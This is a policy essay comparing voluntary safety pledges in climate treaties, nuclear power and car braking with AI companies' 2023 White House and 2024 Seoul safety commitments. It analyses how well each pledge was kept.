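The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, resembled the ozone treaty in several ways but had nothing to deter free riders, as Barrett pointed out within a year. China and India had no limits to meet, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Prominent studies had suggested that the United States would lose by complying, even if every other member complied.

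Kyoto's penalties were also easy to escape. A country that missed its limit for 2008–2012 was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. But it could refuse to join the next period, or hold out for a limit so generous that the penalty made no difference. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2006 they were 28 per cent above that target, and according to Barrett's pamphlet, the government had given up on meeting it.

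Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own pledges. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the UN Environment Programme's latest assessment, which found that emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If countries fully carried out their pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, but bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require a 45 per cent cut. The programme's own summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), gives the gap in 2035 as 16 billion tonnes a year. Even staying below 2°C would require 6 billion tonnes of cuts beyond the pledges.

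Countries are also failing to keep their pledges, but this is the smaller problem. According to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), the world will warm by 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and by 2.8°C if they continue as they are. Perfect compliance would prevent only 0.2°C of warming. Most of the shortfall exists because countries were unwilling to promise more, as Barrett's theory would predict. Countries can also withdraw their promises, and the American withdrawal from the agreement added about 0.1°C to the projection.

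Free riding only partly explains the difference between ozone and climate. A few companies made CFCs for a limited range of products, while greenhouse gases come from almost every part of the economy. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's design mattered a great deal, but calls its starting conditions unusually favourable.

### What a national law cannot reach

The American spray-can ban of 1978 stopped American firms from free riding on each other because all of them had to obey it, but it did not bind European firms. Barrett notes that firms can often make a contract that a court will enforce, whereas states have no such court above them. A national AI law would have the same limit. It could stop developers within one country from free riding on each other and still leave that country's government worried about rivals abroad, especially if the country is the United States or China.

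A government can extend its reach by setting conditions for access to its market, as the ozone treaty's members did. It could require the same safety tests for every AI model sold there, wherever the developer was based. This would be harder to enforce than restrictions on refrigerators, which officials can inspect at a port, because a model can be downloaded or run on computers in another country. The ozone negotiators had also planned to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. They dropped the plan because experts judged it impracticable. The same problem would arise constantly with AI, because inspectors could not tell from a car part which model had helped to design it.

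Other conditions that helped with ozone are missing too. There is no accepted estimate that a government acting alone would gain many times what it spent on AI safety, and governments that hope for a military or commercial lead may see any delay as a loss. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, but a developer that holds back a dangerous model may have nothing as capable to sell instead. Measuring stations in other countries could detect CFC-11 because it drifted across borders, but a secret training run releases no gas that would reveal it.

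Cooperation on AI safety is easier because few countries can build frontier models. In Barrett's model, two countries can always sustain full cooperation, however large the gains from it, but the model assumes that each can see what the other is doing.

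## Two safety pledges that held, in nuclear power and car braking

The ozone treaty lasted partly because its members changed what each country stood to gain by joining. Two American industries also kept safety promises that no treaty, and at first no law, required. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, nuclear operators founded a body to inspect one another's plants, and every operator still belongs to it. In 2016, twenty car makers promised to fit automatic brakes to nearly all their new cars by the 2022–23 production year, and all twenty did.

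### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews in *Hostages of Each Other* to describe how appalling safety practices were in American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island. The operators were hostages of each other because they shared a reputation.

By the end of 1979, nuclear plant operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, watch how people work at each plant, then give the company a report and a list of recommendations. INPO also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 but doesn't publish the grades.

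The grades carry weight because chief executives take them personally. Slides published by the Washington think tank CSIS list the executives' involvement as the first reason for INPO's success. INPO briefs each chief executive directly and asks for action at that level, so a plant manager can't quietly ignore the report. Every company takes part in the annual conference, where the heads of badly run plants have to face the others. The slides describe INPO as independent of the industry, although its board consists of chief and senior executives. But INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, whereas the trade association behind Responsible Care ran the chemical industry's safety code and also lobbied for the industry.

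Insurance gives operators a financial reason to listen to INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. According to Trout, an operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's findings affect the premium. An operator therefore pays more if its plant is badly run, and would lose its NEIL cover if it left INPO to escape inspection.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can revoke an operator's licence when disapproval from the other operators isn't enough. Trout cites an argument by Rees and Neil Gunningham that the lasting threat of tougher regulation keeps the industry's own system working.

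### What happened at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, severely tested INPO's methods. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by TMIA, a local watchdog group, records that INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems "longstanding". In 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators regularly slept on duty.

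Trout, drawing on Rees, reports that INPO caused the dismissal of one nuclear company's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Trout doesn't name the company, but the account fits Philadelphia Electric, which ran Peach Bottom and lost both of its top executives in 1988.

INPO's inspections identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its pressure on the company failed. Most executives may fear their peers' disapproval, but a few will tolerate it, and INPO needed the regulator because it had no power to close a plant itself.

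### How much safer INPO made the reactors

American reactors run better than they did in the early 1980s. A typical reactor then had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year, and by the 2000s it had fewer than one. Reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced around 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Operators therefore earned a private return on good management, since a reactor that isn't running earns nothing.

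INPO's share of the improvement is much harder to determine. Researchers could compare member and non-member chemical plants, but every nuclear operator joined INPO, which left no comparison group. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Trout regards the industry as an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but it always operated alongside a powerful public regulator.

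Fewer shutdowns also don't prove that a catastrophe has become less likely. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years.

Secrecy makes INPO's work even harder to judge. Managers are more willing to admit mistakes in a report that won't reach a newspaper or a court, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade or tell whether INPO is being too lenient.

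A shared reputation gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it can also encourage them to hide problems. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose bad practices at both companies. Other plant owners, who had an interest in keeping the public from learning more about the accident, pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

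The operators did have one advantage, because most American electricity companies in the 1980s sold power in their own regions and did not compete for customers. They could teach each other to run reactors safely without helping a rival, and a company that shut a plant for repairs did not lose its market to another.

### Twenty car makers and a deadline

Car makers compete fiercely, which makes their pledge a harder test. Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect a likely crash, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, challenged the industry to make the technology standard.

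By March 2016, twenty companies with more than 99 per cent of the American market had agreed to the pledge (IIHS, 2016). They promised to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95 per cent of cars and light trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds by the production year beginning in September 2022. They had three more years for heavier vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

The pledge set a low but precise standard. In tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour, the brakes had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. Each company vouched for its own cars and filed yearly figures in a government docket that anyone can read. NHTSA and IIHS then published the companies' results side by side.

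NHTSA reported that in the first year only four of the twenty automakers made the system standard on more than half their cars. About half of the industry's vehicles had it in the second year, up from less than a third, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. The later figures in the table come from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). Each year ends on 31 August.

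| Percentage of light vehicles with the system | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
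| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati, Porsche and Kia were the last to meet the pledge, in the final year allowed. Jaguar Land Rover's zeros are a little misleading, because many of its cars had automatic brakes that the company had not confirmed as meeting the standard. Honda slipped below 95 per cent in 2022 because of supply problems, but recovered before the deadline.

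The figures let outsiders put pressure on particular companies. In 2020 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports, which helped to monitor the pledge, called on the companies lagging behind, "especially Fiat Chrysler", to explain how they would catch up. But a company could stop filing figures once it reached 95 per cent, so outsiders couldn't tell from the public record whether it stayed there.

### What the pledge changed

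Some companies would have fitted automatic emergency brakes anyway. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz already fitted them to at least 96 per cent of their cars in 2017. IIHS and Consumer Reports rated cars with them more highly, and insurers were considering discounts for their owners. Ford's share of cars with them rose from 6 to 91 per cent in two years, long before it had to fit them.

The pledge probably mattered more to the companies that lagged behind. General Motors made slow progress for years, then raised the share of its lighter vehicles with automatic brakes from 73 to 98 per cent in the last year before the deadline. In 2023, 98 per cent of its lighter vehicles had the brakes, but only 6 per cent of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds did. General Motors had the technology, but the deadline for heavier vehicles was still two years away. Ratings may matter less to people who buy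 work trucks, which could explain some of the difference. But Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had already fitted the brakes to all their heavier vehicles.

The pledge also had a flaw that affected heavier vehicles. The later target covered 95 per cent of a company's whole output, so General Motors could meet it with its cars and light trucks while leaving nearly all its heaviest pickups without the brakes.

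Automatic braking works well. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, linked car makers' data to police reports on 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front. The reduction was 46 per cent for 2015–2017 models and 52 per cent for 2021–2023 models. The overall difference is probably too large to be explained by who bought the early systems, though careful drivers may have been more likely to buy them.

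The pledge had a smaller effect than the brakes themselves, because its effect includes only cars that would otherwise have lacked them. IIHS forecast that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The size of the effect depends on how soon the law would have required the brakes without the pledge. In 2016 NHTSA thought a rule could not take effect before 2025. The rule it wrote has a deadline of 2029, so the pledge worked at least six years sooner than the law. But NHTSA might have moved faster, with a simpler rule, if the companies had refused to make the pledge.

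### Why a stricter rule followed

The pledge did much less for people outside the car. It required nothing for pedestrians, and MITRE found that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9 per cent. A driver who avoids hitting the car in front also avoids a repair bill and perhaps an injury. Pedestrians get most of the benefit of a system that detects them, but they don't choose which car the driver buys. Ratings can correct some of this mismatch, but in 2022, after including pedestrian detection in its awards for several years, IIHS reported that most such systems worked poorly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common.

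Congress ordered the government to set a minimum standard in November 2021, before the companies had finished carrying out their pledge. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, rather than merely slow down, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates that full compliance would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

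The companies that had kept the pledge fought the rule. In January 2025, their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal court to review it. The alliance's president had called the regulator's refusal to make major changes "disastrous" and argued that the rule would make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the Trump administration reviews the rule.

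On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA reports that 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid collisions consistently at high speeds and in poor light. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline still stands, and the proposal is open to public comment for 60 days after its official publication. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), calls the delay unnecessary because 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking.

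The car makers kept a promise to do something they could already do fairly cheaply and that their customers valued, but they resisted when the government asked for more. The mandate has not achieved much so far either, because five years after Congress ordered it, no company has had to comply.

### What AI developers share with these industries

The earlier section on theory set out five conditions that help predict whether a pledge will hold. Nuclear operators and car makers met most of them, though in different ways.

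| Condition | Nuclear operators | Car makers | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private return | Reliable plants earn more, and an accident can destroy the operator's own reactor | Better ratings and more attractive cars | Strong for reliability, weak for rare catastrophes |
| Cost against rivals | Low, because most served separate regions | Modest, with one deadline for everyone | High if safety work delays a new model |
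| Visibility of breaches | INPO and other chief executives can see them | Anyone can see them in the yearly figures | Outsiders may not know about models used only inside the company |
| Firms outside the pledge | None | Less than 1 per cent of the market | One can be enough to do serious harm |
| Sanction or threat | Higher premiums and loss of the licence | Bad publicity and a possible rule | Bad publicity and government action, if governments are paying attention |

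Like nuclear operators and car makers, AI developers are few, and like nuclear operators, they share a reputation that one careless company could ruin. Their biggest disadvantage is that they are racing to release models. A car maker that fitted automatic brakes early could still launch its cars on time, and might sell more of them, but an AI developer that delays a model for a month of safety tests loses a month to its rivals.

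AI developers also lack a simple measure of success. Anyone can check whether 95 per cent of a company's cars have automatic brakes. A developer can report that it tested every model, but that means little if some tests were poor. Developers might therefore keep a precise pledge that leaves out the dangers that matter most, as the braking pledge left out pedestrians.

Another approach, modelled on INPO, is for experts from rival companies to examine one another's work in confidence. Competition law could be an obstacle, but in 2014 two American agencies addressed a similar problem by telling companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) cites this guidance and proposes similar reassurance for AI safety.

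The threat behind an AI pledge is also less steady. A nuclear operator can't run a reactor without a federal licence, so the NRC can stop it at any time. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that an implied threat of public anger and government action can make AI companies take their promises seriously too, but only if governments and the public keep watching. Otherwise, Wildeford adds, a company can drop a promise with few consequences.

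### Could compulsory insurance create an INPO for AI?

Trout argued in 2025 that the government could help AI developers build a comparable body by making them buy insurance against catastrophes. Much would depend on the terms of the requirement. If the law required many AI companies to carry around $100 million of general cover, insurers would probably exclude catastrophes where they could and wait for claims before studying the risks closely. The largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries.

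Trout would instead require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more against named catastrophes, such as biological attacks or the failure of critical infrastructure, and could not use its own subsidiary as the insurer. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much coverage. The developers could then form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear operators did. If they failed to agree, the government could make insurance companies provide the coverage jointly, at a higher price.

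Members of a mutual insurer pay for one another's accidents, so they have good reason to inspect one another. They also share the benefit of any research that prevents accidents, so they are less tempted to leave that research to a rival. A careless developer would pay higher premiums before any disaster happened. If inspectors often missed carelessness, the extra premium would have to be larger to deter it.

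Nuclear history gives this idea mixed support. Before Three Mile Island, plant operators already had liability insurance from a company that was not a mutual, and the accident still happened. Since 1975, American law had also required every operator to contribute to the costs of a major accident at any other plant. This gave operators a financial stake in one another's safety, yet they did not create INPO until the accident frightened them. Trout points out that these contributions were due only after a disaster, while a mutual collects premiums in advance. Even so, fear may have motivated operators more than premiums did. If so, a law requiring AI developers to buy insurance might not make them want to police each other.

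Insurers would also find it hard to set prices, because they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Critics doubt that insurers could tell a safer developer from a more dangerous one. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company until it adopts particular safeguards, as they already do with protection against hackers. A government agency would also struggle to judge the risk, since most of the experts work for the developers.

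A mutual might even prefer low standards, because courts often judge whether a company was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If all the developers take few precautions, a court may find none of them negligent, and their insurer pays nothing. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Even then, an insurer has no financial reason to reduce losses above the policy limit. If a safeguard would cut the damage from a disaster from $50 billion to $10 billion, an insurer that owes at most $2 billion would pay the same amount with or without it. Trout expects high limits to keep this problem small, because once the possible loss is large enough, increasing it further may lead developers and insurers to do little more for safety. That seems optimistic for measures that contain a disaster after it has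 begun.

Trout also acknowledges that successful private oversight could discourage the government from building its own expertise in AI. The developers' mutual would then lack a regulator like the one INPO had at Peach Bottom, which understood the evidence and could shut down the plant.

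## The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made safety promises to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in July 2024. These were leading AI companies' first major safety promises to a government. Unlike the nuclear operators, the companies had no body like INPO to inspect them and no regulator that could shut them down.

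### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. Test models by trying to make them misbehave, known as red-teaming, with help from outside experts.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and leaks.
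4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what each major new model can and can't do, including the results of safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Unlike the car makers' pledge, the commitments set no measurable target. The AI companies promised a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", but nobody specified how much testing that meant or had the job of checking.

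The commitments were also narrow. In the July version, promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could release an untested model that equalled GPT-4 without breaking its promises. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which made the promises meaningful for companies behind the leaders.

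Companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises, but they had reason to expect a law. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was on the way. Like the chemical firms that joined 33/50, the companies could not expect their pledge to prevent new rules, only hope that it would influence them.

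### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the White House's wording. For red-teaming, the questions were whether a company used its own staff, whether it used outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the kinds of risk the White House had named. With 16 companies, this produced 480 scores.

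The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. Where a question concerned a particular model, they judged the company by its leading one. Two researchers independently scored every question, and the whole team then settled any disagreements.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, because two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

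The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the commitments better matched the early signatories' existing business practices. The extra two months probably didn't matter much, since both groups had more than a year to act.

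Inflection's result supports this explanation. It signed in July but scored only 37 per cent, no better than many of the companies that joined later. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the ten companies outside it. The high scores therefore seem to reflect being a leading developer more than signing early. This is a selection effect, as in Responsible Care, but here it makes the early signatories look better. The scoring also widened the gap a little, because a company could earn two of the 30 points by belonging to the Forum.

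### Did companies do better where they had more to gain?

If companies mainly keep the promises that benefit them, they should have scored well on testing their own products and protecting their own property, and badly on work that mostly helps others. The table compares the average scores with a rough judgement, not taken from the study, of how much each commitment benefits the company that keeps it.

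| Commitment | Average score | Likely benefit to the company | Problem with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Low | Companies that made no images or audio scored full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | Mixed | Describing a model's abilities also helps to sell it |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Mixed | The wording is especially vague |
| Sharing information | 53% | Low | Every company got one of the four points for joining a government consortium |
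| Red-teaming | 35% | High | Companies got no credit for tests they described too vaguely |
| Helping with society's greatest problems | 35% | Mixed | Ordinary commercial services did not count |
| Rewarding outside reports | 34% | Mixed | Some reward schemes excluded important flaws |
| Securing model weights | 17% | High | Companies may have good reason to keep details secret |

Securing model weights does not fit the pattern. It protects a company's most valuable property, yet it has the lowest score of any commitment, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero. The 11 include Palantir, but the study's detailed tables give Palantir full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23 per cent, which is still the lowest.

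Companies also scored higher on sharing information than on red-teaming, or testing their own products. Leaving out the point that every company got for joining the consortium reduces the information-sharing score to 38 per cent and removes most of this difference. The theory predicts that red-teaming should score higher, but it doesn't even after this adjustment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models.

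The high score for marking AI-generated content partly results from how the scoring worked, but the eight companies that made images or audio still averaged 84 per cent. Much of the benefit of marking goes to people who might otherwise be fooled by a fake picture. Companies may have done well here because a shared technical standard already existed, six of the eight helped to run the group behind it, and adding a label to an image doesn't delay a model by months.

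Private return better explains differences within the public reporting commitment. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues note is good marketing. Only five published safety evaluations, and only five published adversarial testing results. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result helps its rivals and the public but may lose customers.

Journalists used a different method and found a pattern somewhat closer to the theory. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven July signatories about their progress, and six answered. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, inviting outside reports and reporting publicly. But the companies chose what to tell the magazine, so they may have emphasised the work that made them look best.

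### What public documents can't tell us

A zero in the study means the researchers found too little public evidence. A company may have kept its promise and still scored zero, since only one of the eight commitments called for companies to publish their work. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them, because it didn't say whether they covered misuse, risks to society and national security.

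Secrecy is most defensible when it covers how companies protect model weights, since a detailed account of those defences could help a thief. But companies can evidently disclose something about their security without helping thieves much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points for security, and at least one company met each of the three criteria.

Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on outside reports of flaws. A company that wants the public to look for flaws has to publicize the reward, unless it invites only selected people. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and most of them probably had no suitable reward program.

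Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first pledges, cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

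Google, Microsoft and Meta got points for including AI in their reward schemes, but according to Transformer, those schemes excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that such a scheme arguably still met the commitment, because it was so loosely worded. Overall, Stein-Perlman thought most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly.

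Microsoft and Meta also didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the White House had named. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to carry out cyberattacks independently, which could be an early sign of the same danger.

The study by Wang and colleagues cannot show what the pledges changed, because it did not score the signatories' behaviour before July 2023 or compare them with developers that never signed, such as xAI and the French company Mistral. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* pointed out at the time that the signatories already red-teamed their models before release. Companies therefore earned some of their points in the study for practices they already had.

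The Frontier Model Forum is more likely to be a real effect of the commitments. The companies promised to join or create a body for sharing safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum the same month. But the timing is so close that they may have promised something they had already decided to do.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require each company to report, perhaps after six months, what it has done to meet each one and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise. They also want commitments tailored to each company's business, since it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to protect model weights.

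### What Amazon and Google told the Brennan Center

In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories what they had done about each commitment. Amazon (2025) replied with a general account of its approach. It reported extensive in-house testing of its Nova models and work with other companies on ways to test whether models are deceptive or can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

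Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that Amazon used outside red-teamers. Amazon's reply suggests that it worked with outsiders somewhat more than its score implies, but developing a test with another company isn't the same as letting that company test the model.

Google addressed the commitments one by one. Under red-teaming, it listed ongoing tests of its frontier models for misuse and national security risks, and a $10 million fund for independent safety research set up with other developers and philanthropists. Under security, it said that it trains and stores its models on its own infrastructure, where its central security teams can protect them.

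Google's evidence on sharing information was weaker. Google listed contributions to public guidance, a safety benchmark and a government research project, but no case in which it had warned a rival or a government about a particular danger. It also cited its signature on the 2024 Seoul commitments, but signing another voluntary pledge is poor evidence that it had kept the earlier one.

Google said its commitments built on work it had begun in 2014, so it would presumably have done some of this without the White House. Both replies are also the companies' own accounts, written for an organisation that had announced it would judge them.

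### From pledges to rules, and back

Defenders of the commitments argue that they were valuable mainly as preparation for regulation. Several people told Transformer that pledges were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon vice-president, called the commitments a foundation for the company's work with governments around the world.

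There is some evidence for this. President Biden signed the promised executive order in October 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) says the order built on the companies' commitments. But officials were already drafting the order when the second group signed, so they might have issued a similar one without any pledges.

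The commitments also had a serious weakness as prototypes, because nobody systematically recorded how well they worked. Policymakers learn little from a trial if they can't tell which companies took part in earnest. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Transformer in 2024 that voluntary testing would not be enough indefinitely and that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth".

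In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order, and with it the rules that were supposed to follow the voluntary commitments. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the commitments themselves. However, the administration that had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities was no longer in office.

Anthropic had listed the White House commitments on a public page that tracked its promises. Wang and colleagues presented this page as an example for other companies to follow. In March 2025, People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), citing the watchdog group The Midas Project, reported that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honour them.

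It is now unclear whether the commitments still apply. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the text doesn't specify whether a state law would count or who would decide. By July 2026, Anthropic had one document for meeting legal requirements, including California's, and another for its voluntary safety policy. A company could reasonably argue that such laws had replaced some of its 2023 promises, and no official is responsible for deciding which ones.

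## The Seoul commitments on safety frameworks and testing

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The promise was easier to check than the first White House pledges, made ten months earlier, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

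Nine of the sixteen had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven newcomers were xAI, Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

### What the companies signed

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, including before deploying them, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it was reduced. Each also promised to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies repeated most of the White House promises too, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights.

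The companies chose their own thresholds, with advice from their governments "as appropriate", so a company that set its thresholds high enough might never have to stop. It could also change its approach if it publicly explained why. It could keep information secret if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, and the company would decide whether either condition applied.

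The promises applied only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The text did not define deployment or set a deadline for reporting on a particular model, and companies and their critics later argued over both. There was no penalty for breaking the promises. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Tech Monitor, welcomed the pledge but thought it would "obviously" need regulation alongside it.

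### Who published a framework

Nine of the sixteen companies had published a full framework by the Paris summit, several of them only days before it. The table combines their publication dates with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that also covers the four companies that joined after Seoul.

| Outcome | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by the summit or soon after | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
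| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI | – |
| Related document, but no full framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | – |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Critics who judged the frameworks' content as well as their timing were harsher. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises The Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies complied fully, four complied partly and six fell short.

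The two missing frameworks that matter most are Mistral's and Z.ai's, because both companies release capable models that anyone can download. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), both signed at Seoul, but neither had published a framework by 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. The institute's earlier table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), listed Z.ai's framework as published, probably by mistake, since METR's list doesn't include one.

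The institute campaigns for strong action against extreme AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the experts who award its grades share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades with some caution, but whether a company has published a document is a matter of fact.

### A deadline that worked

The pledge seems to have led some companies to adopt safety frameworks. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Nearly all of that growth came within weeks of the Paris deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December.

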